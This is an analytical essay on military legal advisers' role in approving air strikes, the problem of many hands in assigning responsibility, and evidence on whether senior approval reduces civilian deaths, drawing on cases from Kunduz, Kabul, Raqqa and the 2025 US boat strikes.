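Military lawyers advise at almost every stage of a strike, but in American and NATO practice they cannot approve or forbid one. Their influence depends on whether commanders listen to them and whether they can object without losing their jobs. Both became less certain in the United States in 2025, when Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and senior officials reportedly overruled a lawyer who had objected to the boat strikes.

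American military lawyers gained much of their influence after the Vietnam War. The military responded to atrocities and poor discipline in Vietnam by setting up a law of war programme in 1974 and giving lawyers a larger role in operations, according to *The Decaying Legal Culture in the Defense Department*, an analysis in Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power. Critics later complained that lawyers had hampered the bombing over Kosovo, and blamed them for rules of engagement in counterinsurgency campaigns that were much stricter than the law required.

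### From the rules to the operations floor

A lawyer's work begins before anyone has found a target. When a command writes its rules of engagement or asks for more authority, its lawyers explain what the law and existing orders allow and help draft the request. Joint Staff J7 want lawyers on the planning team from the start, because waiting to review the finished plan is too late. But there are too few lawyers for every meeting, so J7 suggest that the senior lawyer decide which meetings matter most and where to accept the risk of having no lawyer.

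If the garage were a planned target in a NATO operation, lawyers would consider it several times. They would discuss with the analysts preparing the target folder whether the rockets made the garage a military objective. A lawyer would also join operations and intelligence staff in supporting the board that validates targets, which the task force commander or a delegate chairs. The staff would then raise any remaining legal points with the commander before final approval. NATO requires formal records of the decision and the advice behind it. US doctrine requires a legal review, though the United States rejected a NATO requirement for a gender adviser to review targets before validation.

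In a dynamic strike, the lawyer may have only seconds to give advice. In *No Legal Objection, Per Se*, Liddick (2021) recalls advising an American special operations task force on the morning it lost a man in a firefight. About four hours after his pager woke him, he was watching three people on a screen. Two had bicycles, and one may have been a boy. His colleagues believed the three had taken part in the firefight or at least sympathised with those who had. When the commander asked whether he had any issues, Liddick answered, "No legal objection," although he was uneasy and wanted to wait.

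He writes that he will never know for certain whether the three deserved to die. Even the legal question seems less settled than his answer implied, because sympathy with the enemy does not make a civilian a lawful target.

### What Article 82 requires

The legal basis for this role is Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires states to make legal advisers available, "when necessary", to advise commanders "at the appropriate level" on applying the conventions and the protocol, and on teaching them to the troops. The United States objects to many other parts of the protocol but accepts this article, according to Dinstein's *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict* (2021). *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats the duty as customary law, which applies in civil wars as well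 as wars between states. Armed groups do not have this duty, but they cannot use the lack of a lawyer to excuse a violation.

Each state chooses which commanders get a lawyer. Armies once considered division headquarters or higher the right level, but they increasingly post lawyers to brigades. In air campaigns, lawyers usually work at the theatre command. The brigade commander authorized to approve the attack on the barn might therefore have a lawyer on staff or have to contact one at a higher headquarters.

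Article 82 does not require commanders to consult a lawyer about every strike or to follow the advice they receive.

### Advice and veto

The ICRC states that legal advisers "do not replace military commanders", who remain responsible for the decision. British doctrine in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Legal Support to Joint Operations* (2018) similarly gives lawyers "an important support role". A lawyer who thinks the strike on the garage would be unlawful can warn the general, even if not asked, and suggest another way to attack, but the general can still order the strike.

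In practice, a lawyer's objection may be enough to stop an attack, as it was in Peter Gersten's account of the hunt for Mullah Omar. Commanders also have personal reasons to follow an objection and to value a lawyer's approval as protection. Dinstein says a court would treat a commander's refusal to follow legal advice as grounds for a heavier sentence. He argues that a commander who relies in good faith on mistaken advice should escape conviction, unless the advice was manifestly wrong. The lawyer who gave the advice could face charges as an accomplice.

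Some commanders reject the idea that lawyers make them too cautious. At an event held by CNAS, a Washington think tank, a former commander said that any excess caution came from commanders themselves. The former commander wanted thorough legal advice to choose where to take risks.

Dinstein, an Israeli scholar, names Israel as the one exception to lawyers' purely advisory role. He writes that lawyers there may veto commanders "de facto", meaning in practice, though without a formal power to do so. He gives no example of a lawyer stopping an attack. He wrote in 2021, so his account does not cover how the veto worked after Israel raised its casualty thresholds in October 2023.

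Israelis have disagreed over whether lawyers belong in the process. The Winograd Commission, which investigated the 2006 war with Hezbollah, concluded that commanders in battle should concentrate on fighting instead of spending time with lawyers. Dinstein replies that Israel attaches lawyers only to the headquarters of large formations, where staff discussions are routine, and that commanders often ask for legal advice.

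Even a firm legal veto would stop only strikes the lawyers consider unlawful. If they accepted that a militant's death could justify 15 expected civilian deaths, they would have no ground to block such a strike. Israel could therefore have had both unusually powerful lawyers and unusually permissive thresholds for civilian deaths.

### Do lawyers restrain force or make it easier to approve?

Two studies based on interviews with military lawyers reach different conclusions about the common assumption that law limits violence in war and that lawyers help it do so.

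Dickinson (2010), in *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield*, interviewed American military lawyers and used organisational theory to explain how lawyers embedded with troops can help produce lawful decisions. They seemed most likely to succeed when their organisation had certain features, and she urged researchers to study its structure and culture. Control over a lawyer's career is part of that structure. Some states place legal advisers entirely under the local commander, while others add overall direction from the defence ministry's legal department. Dinstein thinks uniformed advisers need some distance from the chain of command. Cohen (2025) warns that American military lawyers may harm their chances of promotion by giving sound advice.

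Craig Jones is more sceptical, concluding that close legal supervision has not necessarily made war less violent (Levin and Jones, 2024, *Inside the Kill Chain*). His book *The War Lawyers* (2020) focuses on the United States and Israel and draws on historical research and hundreds of hours of interviews with senior military lawyers. Gregory (2021, *Book Review*) contrasts the book with the prevailing view of law as a moderating force. If Jones is right, a lawyer's approval can make a strike easier to order because it reassures people who might otherwise hesitate.

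Liddick's experience supports both readings. He saw himself as the last obstacle to killing the three people on the screen. But he also felt his colleagues "demanded" he find a way to say yes, and he describes his advice as "a cloak of legality" for the commander's choice.

The same advice can both restrain a strike and enable it. Suppose the lawyer objects to using a large bomb on the garage, the staff switch to a smaller one, and the general approves. The family next door is safer than under the first plan, but without the lawyer's help the general might have called off the strike. Interviews are good evidence of how lawyers understand their work, but they cannot establish how often such advice saved lives. The records NATO requires would be better evidence, since researchers could use them to count the strikes that changed or stopped after a lawyer objected.

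### From "may" to "should"

A lawful strike can still be a bad idea. The general might be legally free to bomb the garage but expect the attack to turn the street's residents against the force. Watching the garage for another day might also lead the drone crew to a larger store of rockets. A lawyer who says "no legal objection" leaves the general to weigh these points, though a general in a hurry can mistake the phrase for a recommendation.

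The way staff treat legal advice makes this mistake more likely. A fellow officer once told Liddick to give only legal advice, because a commander would feel free to ignore other people's doubts but might hesitate over a lawyer's. The officer wanted to keep a lawyer's personal opinions from being mistaken for law. But if the lawyer keeps quiet about moral doubts, the commander hears only that the strike is legal. Army rules allow lawyers to raise relevant moral considerations, and Liddick came to believe that the commander was asking both whether he could strike and whether he should.

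### The dismissals of February 2025

In February 2025 Hegseth fired the judge advocates general of the Army and the Air Force, the most senior lawyers in those services, and made clear that he would also replace the Navy's acting one. He described them as potential "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". He had resented legal limits on combat since serving as an infantry officer in Iraq. Lawfare called the dismissals unprecedented.

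Hegseth also changed how the Pentagon vetted their successors, saying the usual process preserved the status quo. The new top lawyers of the Army and Air Force came from the reserves instead of the active-duty legal corps, which broke with tradition. The Senate confirmed all the replacements by voice vote without hearings. Congress later required the defence secretary to give it a reason for firing a service's top lawyer, but did not restrict the power to fire them.

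President Trump limited legal disagreement more directly, through an executive order that bars executive branch employees from presenting a legal interpretation as the official US position if it contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. Military lawyers could still voice doubts privately, but they could not override either official's interpretation.

Executive Functions sees these changes as an attack on independent legal advice. The newsletter accepts that a president is entitled to choose senior officials and settle legal disputes within the executive branch. But if lawyers may lose their careers for objecting, a commander has less reason to take the lack of an objection as a sign that a strike is lawful.

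### Objections to the boat strikes

Colonel Paul Meagher, the top lawyer at Southern Command, which oversees American forces in the Caribbean, reportedly raised legal concerns about the boat strikes in August 2025, before the first attack. The Independent, citing NBC's sources, reports that similar operations usually follow the lawyer's opinion, although higher officials can overrule it. Higher officials reportedly overruled Meagher, including some from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch.

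The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that any Pentagon lawyers with knowledge of the strikes had raised concerns, according to The Daily Beast's *Pete Hegseth's Own Lawyers Sound the Alarm on Trump's Drug Boat Killings*. He said the administration was on "firm legal ground".

Other reports make the denial harder to believe. Admiral Alvin Holsey, the head of Southern Command and Meagher's superior, stepped down in late 2025, reportedly in part because he disagreed with the strikes. The Justice Department's opinion approving the strikes reportedly included a long section on defences that officials and troops could use if charged over the killings. Executive Functions takes this as a sign that someone in the government doubted the strikes were legal.

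The legal dispute is largely about whether the United States is in an armed conflict with the drug cartels. Trump determined that it is, and the Justice Department's opinion reportedly relied on his determination. Many outside lawyers reject that determination. If they are right, the law of armed conflict cannot justify the killings, even if an admiral checks each boat carefully.

The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025) found that Admiral Bradley consulted Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, the top lawyer of the Joint Special Operations Command, before he ordered the second strike on 2 September. Common Dreams reported a military spokesperson's statement that Bradley "sought advice from his lawyer and then made a decision". Fox News' *Did a military lawyer witness the Venezuela 'double tap' boat strike?* quotes a claim that dozens of lawyers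 were among the hundreds of people who watched. Before these accounts, some critics suspected that the military had kept its lawyers out. The Intercept's *Pentagon Official* (2025) reported that officials and outside experts could hardly believe a military lawyer had approved the first strike.

The White House defended the second strike as self-defence. Some legal scholars say that killing the survivors would have been illegal whether or not there was an armed conflict. The presence of lawyers doesn't settle whether the strike was legal, because it doesn't show what they advised or how freely they could speak.

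In an analysis published by Just Security, former government lawyers see the strikes as the collapse of two safeguards, the independence of the Pentagon's lawyers and officials' deference to their advice. Military lawyers need both because they can advise against a strike but cannot veto it. An article published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an American research centre, argues that legal approval can help an unlawful order succeed, because commanders who suspect the order is illegal are more willing to obey it once their own lawyers have cleared it.

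The campaign continued despite the objections. By late June 2026, American forces had carried out more than 60 strikes and killed more than 210 people, according to *U.S. strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (Associated Press, 2026). *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reports another attack on 30 November. The Pentagon's inspector general is examining whether the military followed its targeting procedure, but not whether the strikes were legal (Associated Press, 2026).

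A formal veto might have delayed the first strike by forcing officials to answer Meagher's objection first, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the campaign. The president's determination that the country was at war would have bound Meagher too, and Hegseth could have replaced him with a lawyer who accepted that determination.

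## Who is responsible when many people approve?

Suppose the general approves the attack on the garage, and it turns out to hold only furniture. The bomb kills the three people next door for no military gain. Everyone involved contributed to the deaths, but each can point to someone else. The drone crew misread a blurred picture, an analyst trusted the crew, and a lawyer advised on the facts the analyst supplied. The general relied on all of them, and the pilot bombed the building the general had approved.

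So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*.

Thompson preferred to ask whether something each person did, or failed to do, helped cause the outcome, and whether that person acted freely and with enough knowledge. Officials' excuses usually deny one or the other, as when they plead that they didn't know or had no choice. Thompson rejected the two usual answers. One blames whoever is at the top, so the general would be to blame even if the analyst had lied. The other blames the whole group, which makes the pilot as guilty as the analyst.

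Thompson (2014) argued in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that more people are responsible under these tests than it first seems. Perhaps nobody at the garage caused the whole disaster, but someone failed to ask for a second picture. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems, because some faults are so common that a competent official should guard against them. The general can know that analysts sometimes misread pictures without foreseeing which analyst will misread which one.

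Even so, he concedes that the harm may exceed what individuals can fairly answer for. He proposes appointing named overseers who must monitor how the organisation works and correct its defects. If they neglect this duty, they can be identified and blamed for the next disaster. He admits the irony of adding more people to solve a problem caused by having too many involved.

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, reached a similar view in *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998). He considered whether to blame the organisation, its head, all its members equally, or each member according to what that person did, and favoured the last. He added that officials need protection when they refuse an order or report wrongdoing, because without it, blaming them for going along is unfair.

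In *Accountability for Killing* (2013), the American political scientist Neta Crawford argues that individual blame does not cover a large class of civilian deaths, which nobody intends but which an armed force's weapons, rules and habits make predictable. She holds the force morally responsible alongside commanders and political leaders, because it can learn from earlier strikes and change its rules. The Hawija bombing fits her account well, because the fault lay largely in the estimation method and not with the analysts who followed it.

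Thompson could accept much of this, because he objects only to holding the organisation *alone* responsible. Individuals still have to bear the consequences and carry out the reforms.

The problem may also be less serious than it appears. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible. In other work, they distinguish a responsibility void, in which no individual is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility in the garage case looks fragmented, because the crew are responsible for the misreading and the analyst for not checking it, but nobody is responsible for the whole outcome.

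### When another reviewer helps

Armed forces add reviewers partly to catch such mistakes. How many the reviewers catch depends on whether they think independently. Suppose three people review each target, and each misses 40 percent of the mistakes in the file.

| How the reviewers work | Share each misses | Share that all three miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each checks independently | 40% | 6.4% |
| All rely on the same faulty source | 40% | 40% |
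| Each checks independently but relaxes because others will check | 80% | 51.2% |

In the first row, the chance that all three reviewers miss an error is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent. In the second, all three miss the same errors, so the extra two add only the appearance of agreement. In the third, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 percent, which is worse than the 40 percent that one careful reviewer would miss alone. If the presence of colleagues makes each reviewer miss more than about 74 percent of errors, the force would do better with one reviewer who knows that nobody else will look.

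Real approval chains probably mix these patterns. If half of all errors came from a shared source and the other half could be checked independently, 23.2 percent of errors would get through. Reviewers can also block strikes on valid targets. If each reviewer wrongly rejected 10 percent of valid targets and any one of them could block a strike, together they would block about 27 percent of strikes on valid targets.

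The strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is an example of the second row, because reviewers checked the coordinates against a database that contained the same mistake.

### The Kunduz hospital

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, had sent its coordinates to American forces days earlier.

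According to the American military's investigation, Afghan troops had asked for an attack on a different building, which the Taliban had seized from the Afghan intelligence service. The gunship's crew had taken off in a hurry without the usual briefing or the no-strike list. When they entered the coordinates, their sensors pointed at an open field, so they looked for a building that matched the description and settled on the hospital, several hundred metres from the real target. The American ground commander who authorised the attack could see neither building.

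About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram air base. Staff there had access to the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it. Unlike the checks in the Belgrade case, this one was independent, but staff had little time to carry it out.

The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. The penalties included reprimands and removal from command, but nobody faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital, although investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. MSF wanted an independent inquiry but did not get one. The penalties reached several levels of command, much as Thompson would want, but they were light for 42 deaths. This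 may be an example of the gap he describes between what individuals did and the harm that followed.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, as American troops were leaving Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine members of his family, including seven children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the airport, and the military expected another attack.

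Analysts had linked a white Toyota to the Islamic State and followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours. They thought the containers he loaded held explosives, but the containers probably held water. The commander of the strike cell, the team running the drones, approved the attack after Ahmadi drove into his family's courtyard.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, though he thought this was easy to miss in real time. He found no violation of the law and no criminal negligence. He recommended assigning someone in the strike cell to challenge the team's conclusions.

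Several people had watched the same car with the same suspicion, so their case was close to the second row of the table. Eight hours of surveillance may have made them more confident without giving them a separate reason to believe the suspicion. Said's proposed challenger would help only if that person had other information or was at least truly willing to disagree.

General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, said publicly that he was "fully responsible" for the strike. Thompson calls it a familiar ritual for leaders to accept responsibility and suffer few consequences, and warns that this often ends the search for those at fault. Here the search continued after McKenzie's statement with Said's inquiry, but in December 2021 Lloyd Austin, by then the defence secretary, accepted his commanders' recommendation to punish nobody.

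Said excuses the strike cell too easily, at least morally, because confirmation bias is a common fault that a competent commander should expect. It is harder to say whether the cell should have been punished, given the fear of a second bombing and how little time it had.

### The second boat strike

The people who ordered the second strike on the boat near Venezuela on 2 September 2025 knew they had live video of two survivors. The main dispute is over what Hegseth had told Admiral Bradley to do.

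The Washington Post's original report, as reproduced by Airwars, cited two people with direct knowledge of the operation who described a spoken directive from Hegseth. One of them summarised it as an order "to kill everybody". The Post reported that Bradley ordered the second strike to comply with that directive.

Five American officials gave a different account to Savage, Barnes and colleagues, in *Hegseth ordered a lethal attack but not the killing of survivors*. They agreed that Hegseth had ordered a strike to kill the people aboard and destroy the boat and its cargo. But they said his directive did not cover what to do if the first missile failed to do all of this, and that he gave Bradley no further orders during the attack. Bradley ordered both the first missile and the later ones.

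Bradley told lawmakers in a closed briefing that he had received no order to kill everyone or refuse quarter, Groves and Mascaro (2025) reported in *Navy admiral tells lawmakers there was no 'kill all' order from Hegseth*. After the briefings, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, summed up the order as "Destroy the drugs, kill the 11 people on the boat."

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a commander ordered to kill 11 people could think that two survivors left the job unfinished, even if the order did not mention survivors. The best-supported reading is that Bradley made the decision under authority Hegseth had delegated, and that Hegseth's instructions may have encouraged it. Lawmakers at the briefings could not settle the point because they received neither the written orders nor recordings of the spoken ones.

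Officials' statements left it unclear who was in charge. Michigan Public's *White House defends strikes on boat survivors* (2025) quotes President Trump as saying that he "wasn't involved" and relied on Hegseth. Earlier the same day, the Pentagon's press secretary had said that the secretary and the president "are the ones directing these strikes".

People who saw the video also disagree about what it shows. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, saw two men trying to right a boat full of drugs so they could "stay in the fight", while Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, saw two people in clear distress with no way to move. Some viewers thought the men were waving for help or surrendering. A US official told The Intercept that Bradley did not see it as a "two-arm surrender".

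One official told Savage and his colleagues that American forces had intercepted a survivor's radio messages to traffickers. But Bradley and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reportedly testified that the survivors were not believed to have any communications equipment, according to *The Troubling Defense of the Second Strike* (Anderson and Orpett, 2025). If the testimony is right, Bradley's fear that other traffickers would recover the cocaine was largely speculation.

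It is also uncertain what the lawyer advised. A lawmaker told The Intercept that Bradley said his lawyer had judged a second strike lawful and that nobody in the room had objected. But The Independent reports that Bradley did not reveal the lawyer's view.

Shared approval would not excuse an order to kill the survivors. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order, which troops must refuse. Bradley says he was aiming at the boat and its cargo. Geoffrey Corn, formerly the Army's senior adviser on the law of war, told Savage and his colleagues that this would complicate the case, though he considers the whole attack illegal because there was no armed conflict. Anderson and Orpett reply that even an attack on the cargo would have to justify killing two people, when the United States could have intercepted the wreck instead. Their argument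 seems hard to rebut, since the boat could not get away.

No public punishment has followed. Bradley became head of Special Operations Command about a month after the strike. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, dropped his inquiry in December 2025, according to *House Republican drops his inquiry into Sept. 2 boat strikes* (Flaherty, 2025). The Daily Herald reported that his Senate counterpart, Roger Wicker, said he had seen "no evidence of war crimes". Smith, who is seeking to lead the House committee, has called for greater scrutiny of military operations abroad, according to *Congressman calls for tougher Pentagon oversight in bid for committee chair* (Sampson, 2026). Hegseth still described the campaign as lawful when he faced calls for his impeachment in November 2026. *Hegseth calls boat strikes ‘lawful’ and 'successful' after calls for impeachment*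 (Roza, 2026) put the campaign's death toll at 240 or more.

### Does naming one commander solve the problem?

Armed forces reply to Thompson that although many people may contribute to a strike, one named commander holds engagement authority and must answer for it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply this idea to vetting, an optional step in which intelligence agencies examine a target that the commander thinks the staff could easily misidentify. Under the Joint Chiefs' 2018 doctrine, the agencies' responses clarify the risk and uncertainty but do not restrict the commander's authority. The responses are "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike", so a commander who hits the wrong target could not use the agencies' agreement as an excuse.

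The rule discourages commanders from taking less care just because others have checked. But it could make analysts less careful if the risk belongs entirely to someone else. It also does not give the commander better information. Naming the commander settles who must explain the strike, but the commander may still have a good excuse.

Gregory McNeal, an American law professor, traced the process from the first proposal of a name to the strike in *Targeted Killing and Accountability* (2014), and examined whom the officials involved had to answer to. He found more internal checks than many critics had assumed, including military investigations and reviews within the bureaucracy. Outsiders could see little of how well these checks worked, so he recommended publishing more about the results of strikes and creating independent reviews.

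McNeal shows that investigators can trace a strike to individuals. The Kunduz and Kabul cases suggest that investigators do not consistently treat the approving commander as the person responsible. After Kunduz, the military spread the penalties among 16 people. After Kabul, it punished neither the commander who approved the strike nor the people who supplied the mistaken evidence. Investigators judge a commander by what he reasonably believed at the time, so an analyst's error can excuse the commander, while the analyst can say that someone else made the decision.

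This leniency makes sense because commanders who expect punishment for every honest mistake may hide mistakes or refuse justified strikes. But a commander who doesn't deserve a penalty may still owe the public an explanation, and outsiders can judge it only if they can see the orders and the evidence. The Intercept's *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (2026) reports that Congress has withheld a quarter of the travel budget for Hegseth's office until the Pentagon delivers unedited video of the strikes and overdue reports on its orders. The Pentagon has also refused to release footage that allegedly shows American forces killing shipwrecked survivors, according to POGO's *One Year and 227 Deaths Later, the Public Still Doesn't Have Answers*, and the administration is fighting to stop even a judge from watching it.

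## Does approval at a higher level reduce civilian harm?

Requiring a more senior person to approve a strike probably saves civilians in some cases, but no public study has measured how many. The best evidence comes from Afghanistan, where civilian deaths from air attacks fell steeply after commanders tightened the rules in 2009. Those rules mainly limited what troops could bomb, so the fall is weak evidence about who should approve strikes. In several of the deadliest strikes since then, everyone in the approval chain seems to have shared the same mistaken belief about the people or explosives at the target.

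### What a fair test needs

It is tempting to compare the deaths in strikes that generals approved with the deaths in strikes that colonels approved. This misleads, because armed forces deliberately send the riskier strikes to the generals. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes:

| Strikes | Who approved them | Civilian deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 in open country | Colonels | 90 | 0.1 |
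| 100 near homes | Generals | 100 | 1.0 |
| The same 100 near homes, if generals had not reviewed them | Colonels | 200 | 2.0 |

In these invented figures, the generals look ten times as dangerous as the colonels, although the generals' review halved the deaths near homes. A real researcher would have only the first two rows, because nobody can repeat the same strikes with a different approver. The researcher's data would also omit any strikes the generals refused and the people saved by those refusals.

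Comparing civilian deaths before and after a rule change avoids this problem but creates another, because commanders tend to change the rules when the fighting changes. The coalition against Islamic State delegated more authority in December 2016, during the battle for Mosul. It then fought through the crowded west of the city and through Raqqa in Syria, so civilian deaths would probably have risen no matter who approved the strikes.

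The casualty cutoff could be a better test. If the cutoff is 10 expected civilian casualties, the local commander can decide on a strike with an estimate of 10, but a strike with an estimate of 11 goes to a higher level. The two strikes pose almost the same danger to civilians, so if senior review reduces civilian deaths, deaths per proposed strike should drop just above the cutoff. Researchers would need the estimate for every proposed strike, the rank of the approver, a record of refusals and a reliable count of the dead. No armed force appears to have published all of these.

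The number of civilian deaths is itself uncertain. The coalition carried out 34,826 strikes between August 2014 and April 2020 and acknowledged killing at least 1,377 civilians, or about one for every 25 strikes, according to the *Monthly Civilian Casualty Report* (2020) from its task force, CJTF-OIR. But when the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq for The New York Times Magazine in 2017, they found that one strike in five had killed a civilian, which they put at more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. If official counts miss most deaths, differences between approval levels might only reflect how carefully commanders investigated.

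### Afghanistan after 2009

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO and American forces in Afghanistan, used a tactical directive to tell leaders at every level to scrutinise and limit air strikes on homes. Troops could bomb or shell residential compounds only under narrow conditions, which he kept secret. They could still defend themselves if they had no other option.

The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted the civilians killed by the Afghan government and its international allies:

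| Year | All civilian deaths caused by these forces | Deaths from air attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 828 | 552 |
| 2009 | 596 | 359 |
| 2010 | 440 | 171 |

Civilian deaths from air attacks fell by 69 percent in two years, even though the number of American troops roughly tripled and insurgents killed more civilians each year. The fall is hard to explain unless NATO and Afghan forces changed how they fought.

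McChrystal's directive may not account for all of the drop in civilian deaths. It was in effect for only half of 2009, and NATO had issued a similar one in September 2008. A few disasters also inflate the early figures. In August 2008, for example, American-led forces killed about 90 civilians in the village of Azizabad, by the UN's count.

It is even harder to attribute fewer deaths to higher-level approval, because McChrystal's main restriction was on bombing homes. That is closer to a rule about outcomes than a rule about who may approve a strike. A lieutenant who pulled back instead of calling in aircraft against a house would have reduced deaths without any general reviewing the request. The Afghan figures are good evidence that firm limits from the top can protect civilians, but in these figures the effect of the limits can't be separated from that of closer scrutiny by senior officers.

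### Did delegation raise the death toll in Iraq and Syria?

The most direct official answer comes from a study of American air and artillery strikes in the Middle East and Africa between 2015 and 2017. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered it in December 2017, according to the Department of Defense's *Report on Civilian Casualty Policy* (2019), and researchers at the National Defense University carried it out. According to The Cipher Brief, they found temporary increases in confirmed civilian casualties but concluded that delegating engagement authority was not a major factor in the war on Islamic State.

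This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Just Security points out that the researchers said in their first footnote that they had not tried to explain why casualties rose, so their study can hardly rule out a cause. The Pentagon also blacked out the whole section on fighting in cities, which covers the main rival explanation. The conclusion could still be right, but readers cannot check it from the public version.

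American-backed forces took Raqqa from Islamic State between June and October 2017. The fighting left an estimated 60 to 80 percent of the city uninhabitable. Amnesty International and Airwars counted more than 1,600 civilian deaths from coalition attacks, about ten times as many as the coalition had then acknowledged. RAND's *Understanding Civilian Harm in Raqqa and Its Implications for Future Conflicts* (2022) traces much of the harm to decisions made before any single strike. The coalition surrounded the city while civilians were still inside, and it relied on aircraft and artillery because it had few troops of its own on the ground.

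If RAND is right, approving each strike in Raqqa at a higher level might have changed little. A general reviewing a strike on one building would consider the family inside, but the battle plan had already made thousands of such decisions necessary. Senior commanders may reduce civilian harm more by changing the plan than by checking each target.

The Department of Defense Inspector General (2021) asked the narrower question of whether Central Command and its task forces had followed their own procedures. Investigators reviewed a sample of strikes by conventional forces in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan and concluded that the commands had followed the rules for choosing targets and approving strikes between June 2015 and November 2019. But they found that reports of civilian casualties might contain errors and omissions, which made it harder for commanders to learn from them.

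A commander can obtain every required approval and still bomb a house full of people, because the procedure only requires people to act reasonably on the information they have. The inspector general's evaluation is evidence against the idea that commanders routinely ignored the approval rules, but it does not establish that the rules reduced civilian harm. It also did not cover special operations forces, whose strikes were the subject of a separate, classified evaluation in 2019.

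### Mistakes that keep a decision low

The Joint Staff attributes most collateral damage incidents to misidentified targets. A casualty cutoff cannot detect these errors, because the staff who estimate casualties count only the people they believe to be civilians.

The more confident a crew is when it mistakes civilians for fighters, the lower the level at which the strike is approved. Suppose the drone crew at the garage see three plumbers carrying pipes and take them for fighters moving rockets. Nobody else is nearby, so the staff estimate zero civilian casualties and the brigade commander can approve the attack alone. If the crew had recognised the men as civilians, there would have been no target, and if they had been unsure, someone might have asked for more surveillance.

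Researchers at the National Defense University disagreed about how often troops mistake civilians for the enemy. Their study found that civilians die mainly in two ways, through misidentification or as bystanders in an attack on a real enemy, but concluded that the rules for positive identification were clear enough not to increase the risk. Two members of the group dissented, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Pentagon; Review of Civilian Casualties resulting from United States operations*. They objected that the study relied on interviews, even though troops who misidentify someone are generally unaware of it. They also thought the military's reports on the war against Islamic State had probably undercounted these mistakes, because the United States had few troops on the ground and its process for assessing outside reports was sometimes too restrictive.

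The New York Times later found support for the dissenters. In 2021 Azmat Khan and her colleagues published a review of more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties, and visited many of the sites. The military found that misidentification was involved in only 4 percent of the cases in which it accepted that civilians had died. At the sites the Times visited, misidentification was involved in 17 percent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The sites were not a random sample, so the true share could be higher or lower. But the gap is what one would expect if crews mistake civilians for fighters and then record them as enemy dead.

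Other deadly strikes hit a real target but followed a mistake about what else was there. An American general approved the 2015 bombing of Hawija, and a Dutch officer could have kept the Dutch aircraft out of it. But a Dutch commission concluded in January 2025 that the Netherlands had depended too heavily on American information. Dutch approval was therefore a poor check on the American decision, and the estimate that both countries relied on did not account for the explosives in the factory.

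The March 2017 bombing in Mosul's al-Jadida district, which a brigadier general approved under authority delegated a few months earlier, is weaker evidence against that delegation than it may appear, because his superior would have had the same faulty information. Both would have known about two snipers but not about the families sheltering below them. A more senior officer might still have asked why two snipers required a 500-pound bomb, or whether the Iraqi troops could wait until the weather allowed drones to observe the site. But he would have needed time and a sceptical attitude to ask, and a higher-ranking officer doesn't necessarily have either.

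Senior review is most likely to stop these strikes when it brings in new information. The hospital at Kunduz was on a no-strike list at headquarters, so a slower check there could have saved it. Before the Kabul drone strike, however, the people watching the car had the same suspicion about it, and a more senior officer watching the same video might have agreed.

### Strikes in the name of self-defence

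Some strikes in Syria avoided senior review because the people who ordered them called them self-defence. Talon Anvil was a secret American strike cell, run by special operations forces, that directed drones and aircraft against Islamic State from 2014 to 2019. Former officials told The New York Times in 2021 that its members found the checks on offensive strikes too slow. Around 2017 the cell began to call nearly every strike self-defence, even when the target was miles from any fighting, because defensive strikes needed far fewer approvals.

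Larry Lewis, the analyst who had called for tests of the Pentagon's estimates, had seen its classified data on Syria. He told the newspaper that the civilian casualty rate there was ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan and had risen every year the cell operated. The battles in Syria were often fiercer and closer to homes, so the self-defence label can't be the only reason for the difference. Some former members of the cell also said that colleagues had pointed drone cameras away from targets just before impact. If so, the official count for these strikes is especially unreliable.

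The same special operations task force called in the air strike on 18 March 2019 at Baghuz, Islamic State's last pocket of territory in Syria. An American jet dropped a 500-pound bomb on a crowd by a river, then much larger bombs on survivors. Officers at the air operations centre in Qatar were watching through another drone with a sharper camera, and were shocked to see women and children. The ground commander did not need the officers' approval because he had judged the strike necessary to defend allied Syrian troops.

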